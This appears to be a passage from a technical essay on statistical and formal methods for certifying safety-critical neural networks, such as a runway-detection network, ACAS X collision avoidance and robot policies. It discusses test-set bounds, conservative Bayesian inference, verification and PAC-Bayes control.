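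CBI can also carry evidence over to a retrained network, which an ordinary test-set bound cannot do. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. For the runway network, suppose the old version passed 830 images without an error, and the assessor was 90% confident before testing that it met its goal. If φ is 99%, the new version needs about 240 error-free images of its own. If φ is 80%, it needs about 2,200, far more than the 830 that sufficed for the old version.

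Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox for cars. They attribute it to the difference between a strong prior belief that the old version met its goal and the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. The formula could still help with frequent small updates, if somebody can justify a φ of 99%. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a very long error-free record for the old version can make it harder to gain confidence in the new one, because the new version is then less likely to match that record.

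### Whether a generalisation bound can supply the prior

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) apply CBI to deep networks in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*. They mention generalisation bounds as one possible source of prior confidence.

I don't expect this to work with present bounds. To use a bound as a prior, the assessor sets g to the bound's limit and θ to its confidence, 1 − δ, although strictly δ does not describe one particular network. Every training-set bound for the runway network has had a limit above the requirement. This puts g above r, so the formula's guaranteed confidence is zero however many error-free tests follow. If a bound's limit is below the requirement at 95% confidence, the developers have already reached their target and don't need a test.

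A bound that misses the requirement at high confidence could still give the developers a useful weak prior by meeting it at moderate confidence, but this will rarely happen because accepting less confidence barely helps a generalisation bound. For the runway network, lowering the confidence from 95% to 50% raises the PAC-Bayes budget only from 91 to 93 nats.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues mostly look elsewhere for prior confidence. They divide the true error into three parts:

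- the error that no classifier could avoid, for instance because people disagree about the correct label
- the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture
- the further error of the trained network compared with that best one.

They hope that good development work can give some confidence that the second and third parts are zero, just as careful engineering gives some confidence that conventional software has no faults. They list the remaining difficulties as open challenges. Perfection is a much less plausible goal for a network with 25 million parameters than for a short program that engineers can verify, but the formula works just as well with a modest goal.

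A track record would be more convincing. If 29 earlier networks from the same process had all met the goal of 1 in 10,000, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such networks do. But showing that each network met the goal takes about 30,000 error-free images, or 870,000 in total. A company with many similar products in service might have that much evidence, but the first applicant in a new field will not.

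For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. This is the best way I can see to get a strong prior, although it draws little on learning theory. For the runway network, the simple system would have to detect vehicles by some other means.

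### Proofs about regions of images

Walker and Lomuscio add proofs about whole regions of images to a test-set bound. Their closed formula improved the bound only slightly, but a second formula, which has to be solved numerically, could improve it much more. For 100 test images and an observed error of 5%, their table lists a 30% reduction in the bound if the verified region contains 12% of all images, and a 75% reduction if it contains 34%.

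Walker and Lomuscio calculated these gains from an assumed region. They did not verify a network and measure how much of the distribution the proofs covered. Walker concedes in a summary, *Tightening the Verification of PAC Bounds using Formal Verification Results*, that the practical effect "remains to be seen".

The second formula also cannot be right, because it can give an upper limit below zero. This happens at 95% confidence when the verified region contains 90% of images and the network makes two errors on 100 test images. The mistake seems to be treating the error rate outside the region as an estimate of the error rate over all images. The closed formula relies on a similar step, so its smaller improvement also needs a new proof.

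A simple argument suggests that the proof adds little. Each random test image produces an error with probability equal to the true error rate, wherever the errors lie. The number of errors therefore follows the same binomial distribution with or without the proof, and the exact limit on that rate stays the same.

Looking at where the test images fall doesn't help much either. If the region contains 90% of images, about 2,000 of the 20,000 test images lie outside it, and all 12 errors must be among them. The exact limit on the error rate outside the region is then about 0.97%. Multiplying this by the 10% of images outside the region gives 0.097%, the limit the developers started with, so the proof only saves them some labelling.

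Walker hopes verification researchers will aim for regions that are large in probability rather than size. That would be a better target for approvals, because a region that contains almost no real photographs adds almost nothing to a limit on the true error.

### Following every possible training run

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use verification on the training process instead of the finished network. To limit how much the loss could change if someone replaced training examples, they use a method called Abstract Gradient Training, which works as follows:

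1. For each weight, the software stores a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value.
2. At every training step, it updates these limits so that they contain the weight that training would have produced from any data set differing in at most k examples.
3. After training, it passes an input through the network, using the whole range of each weight, and gets a range of possible losses.
4. The width of that range limits how much replacing k examples could change the loss on that input.

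The ranges are always wide enough, but they are often much too wide, and they widen with network depth and training length. This restricts the method to small models. On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker reduced each digit to 50 numbers and certified networks with a hidden layer of 4 to 32 units. On ImageNet, they certified a small classifier with one to five hidden layers, placed on top of a ResNet-18 whose weights stayed fixed. With one hidden layer, this classifier has roughly 8,000 weights, about one three-thousandth as many as the runway network. They also certified small classifiers on top of fixed language models, including Gemma-4-E2B, to detect hate speech. Each of these experiments used 500 training examples.

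Within this range the method is practical. The calculations took a few seconds, and the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier mathematically valid bounds. But the version that averages over inputs needs a separate validation set, which an applicant could instead use for an ordinary test. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and the default settings, the bound cannot fall below about 7% of the range of possible losses. An ordinary test with no errors on those 1,000 examples would limit the true error to 0.3%.

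A regulator needs the version for the network actually trained, but that version is far looser. With 500 examples, it is about 56 times the largest change in loss that replacing the entire training set could cause. To certify a gap of 0.1, the loss on any input would therefore have to differ by less than 0.002 between any two training sets, which would mean the network had learned almost nothing from its data.

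Abstract Gradient Training looks more useful for bounding how much harm a few bad training examples could do. Researchers already use it to bound the effect of deliberately poisoned data. A regulator might want such a bound if the applicant bought its labels from a supplier, and a held-out test cannot provide one.

### Checking every input

Christensen and colleagues use a design they call a *Safety Net*, which combines networks checked at every grid point with stored corrections, without using statistics. They build it into simplified versions of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa for piloted aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones.

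The raw tables of advice for ACAS X take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced horizontal table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues therefore use neural networks to compress the tables. The sizes below are in mebibytes (MiB), each about 1.05 million bytes.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
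|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On an ordinary processor, either system answers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and ACAS X needs one answer per second. An inaccurate network makes the system larger but no less safe, because the stored corrections cover all its errors.

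Christensen and colleagues trained the networks on all the grid points and neither had nor needed held-out data. Overfitting is welcome here, since the network only has to reproduce a known table. Unlike any test-set bound, the result needs no assumption about independence or about how often each situation occurs, so a distribution shift among the grid points cannot invalidate it.

Christensen and colleagues argue that a generalisation gap of exactly zero satisfies EASA's objectives LM-04, LM-14 and several others. This is their own reading, and they do not report that EASA has accepted it. The argument is convincing for the grid points, but aircraft also operate at points between them.

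The turning system's grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing, so rounding to the nearest one can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At the longest distances, rounding can also misplace that aircraft by up to 4,000 feet. The original systems interpolated between grid points instead of rounding. In 2021, Damour and colleagues built a Safety Net that covered whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

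The method may also be hard to scale to the real ACAS X. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full turning system would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 in theirs. If the networks still got 99.65% right, the corrections for 40 such parts would take roughly 35 gigabytes in the current format. A more compact format they propose would reduce this to about 2 gigabytes, which is still too much for that flight computer.

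There are far too many possible camera images to list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10 to the power of 362,500 different values. Rounding each image to the most similar stored one would not solve this, because a distant vehicle may occupy only a few pixels, and the nearest stored image could easily be one without the vehicle. Text has the same problem. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10 to the power of 94 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and changing one word, such as "not", can reverse the right answer.

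Developers can still exhaustively check the simpler software around such a network. For example, a rule that combines the network's last ten answers, each "clear" or "blocked", has only 1,024 possible inputs. Checking them all would prove that the rule works as intended, but it would not establish an upper limit on how often the network gives the rule wrong answers.

### Choosing models and planning data collection

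Theory can help developers even if it produces no number for the regulator. They can use a complexity measure computed from the training images to choose among 100 networks without using any test images. A poor measure may lead them to choose a worse network, but it cannot invalidate the final test.

The measure should still have a record of ranking similar networks correctly, since some norm-based measures tend to favour the worse ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also warn that a change to the training method may lower their bound only because it makes the verification software's ranges less exaggerated, without improving the network.

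Statistical theory also helps developers plan how much data to collect. Suppose they believe that their network fails on 3 approaches in 10,000, and they have to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If they test about 10,500 independent approaches and allow at most 5 failures, a network with the failure rate they expect has a 90% chance of passing. Knowing this before the flights begin could help them avoid a failed application.

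Planning the training set is less exact. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on handwritten digits, the error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the number of training images, so halving the error took about five times as many images. The runway developers could estimate how their own error changes with n by training on a quarter, a half and all of their images. If the curve is nearly flat, they should probably look for conditions missing from the training set instead of collecting more similar images.

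### Robots that learn from a few environments

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues applied PAC-Bayes bounds to robots, an approach they call PAC-Bayes control. A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns its sensor readings into movements. Each example is a whole environment, such as a room with obstacles, instead of a labelled image, and the loss is a cost between 0 and 1 for the robot's run through that environment. The bound limits the policy's average cost in new environments from the same distribution. Majumdar and colleagues trained policies to minimise this bound and tested the approach on simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone.

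Counting environments avoids one of the runway developers' mistakes. The thousands of sensor readings from one run count as a single example, so it doesn't matter how strongly they depend on each other.

The approach is most attractive when environments are expensive and the set of candidate controllers is limited. Suppose engineers have 1,000 independent environments and a list of 1,000 controllers written down in advance. If they pick one that crashes in none of the environments, the union bound limits its crash rate in new environments to about 1%, at 95% confidence, even though they used all their data to choose it.

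A held-out test would need about 300 environments to give the same limit, leaving 700 for choosing the controller. If including those 300 would noticeably improve the choice, the training-set bound is the better option. Holding out more environments would lower the test's limit, to about 0.6% with 500.

A large neural policy loses this advantage unless training moves it very little from its prior. With 1,000 environments and no crashes, a PAC-Bayes bound can certify a crash rate of at most 1% only if training moves the policy no more than about 3 nats from its prior. Engineers can easily generate more environments in a simulator, but the bound then covers only simulated environments. Before relying on the bound for real rooms, they would have to show that the simulator produces obstacles, lighting and sensor faults about as often as real rooms do.
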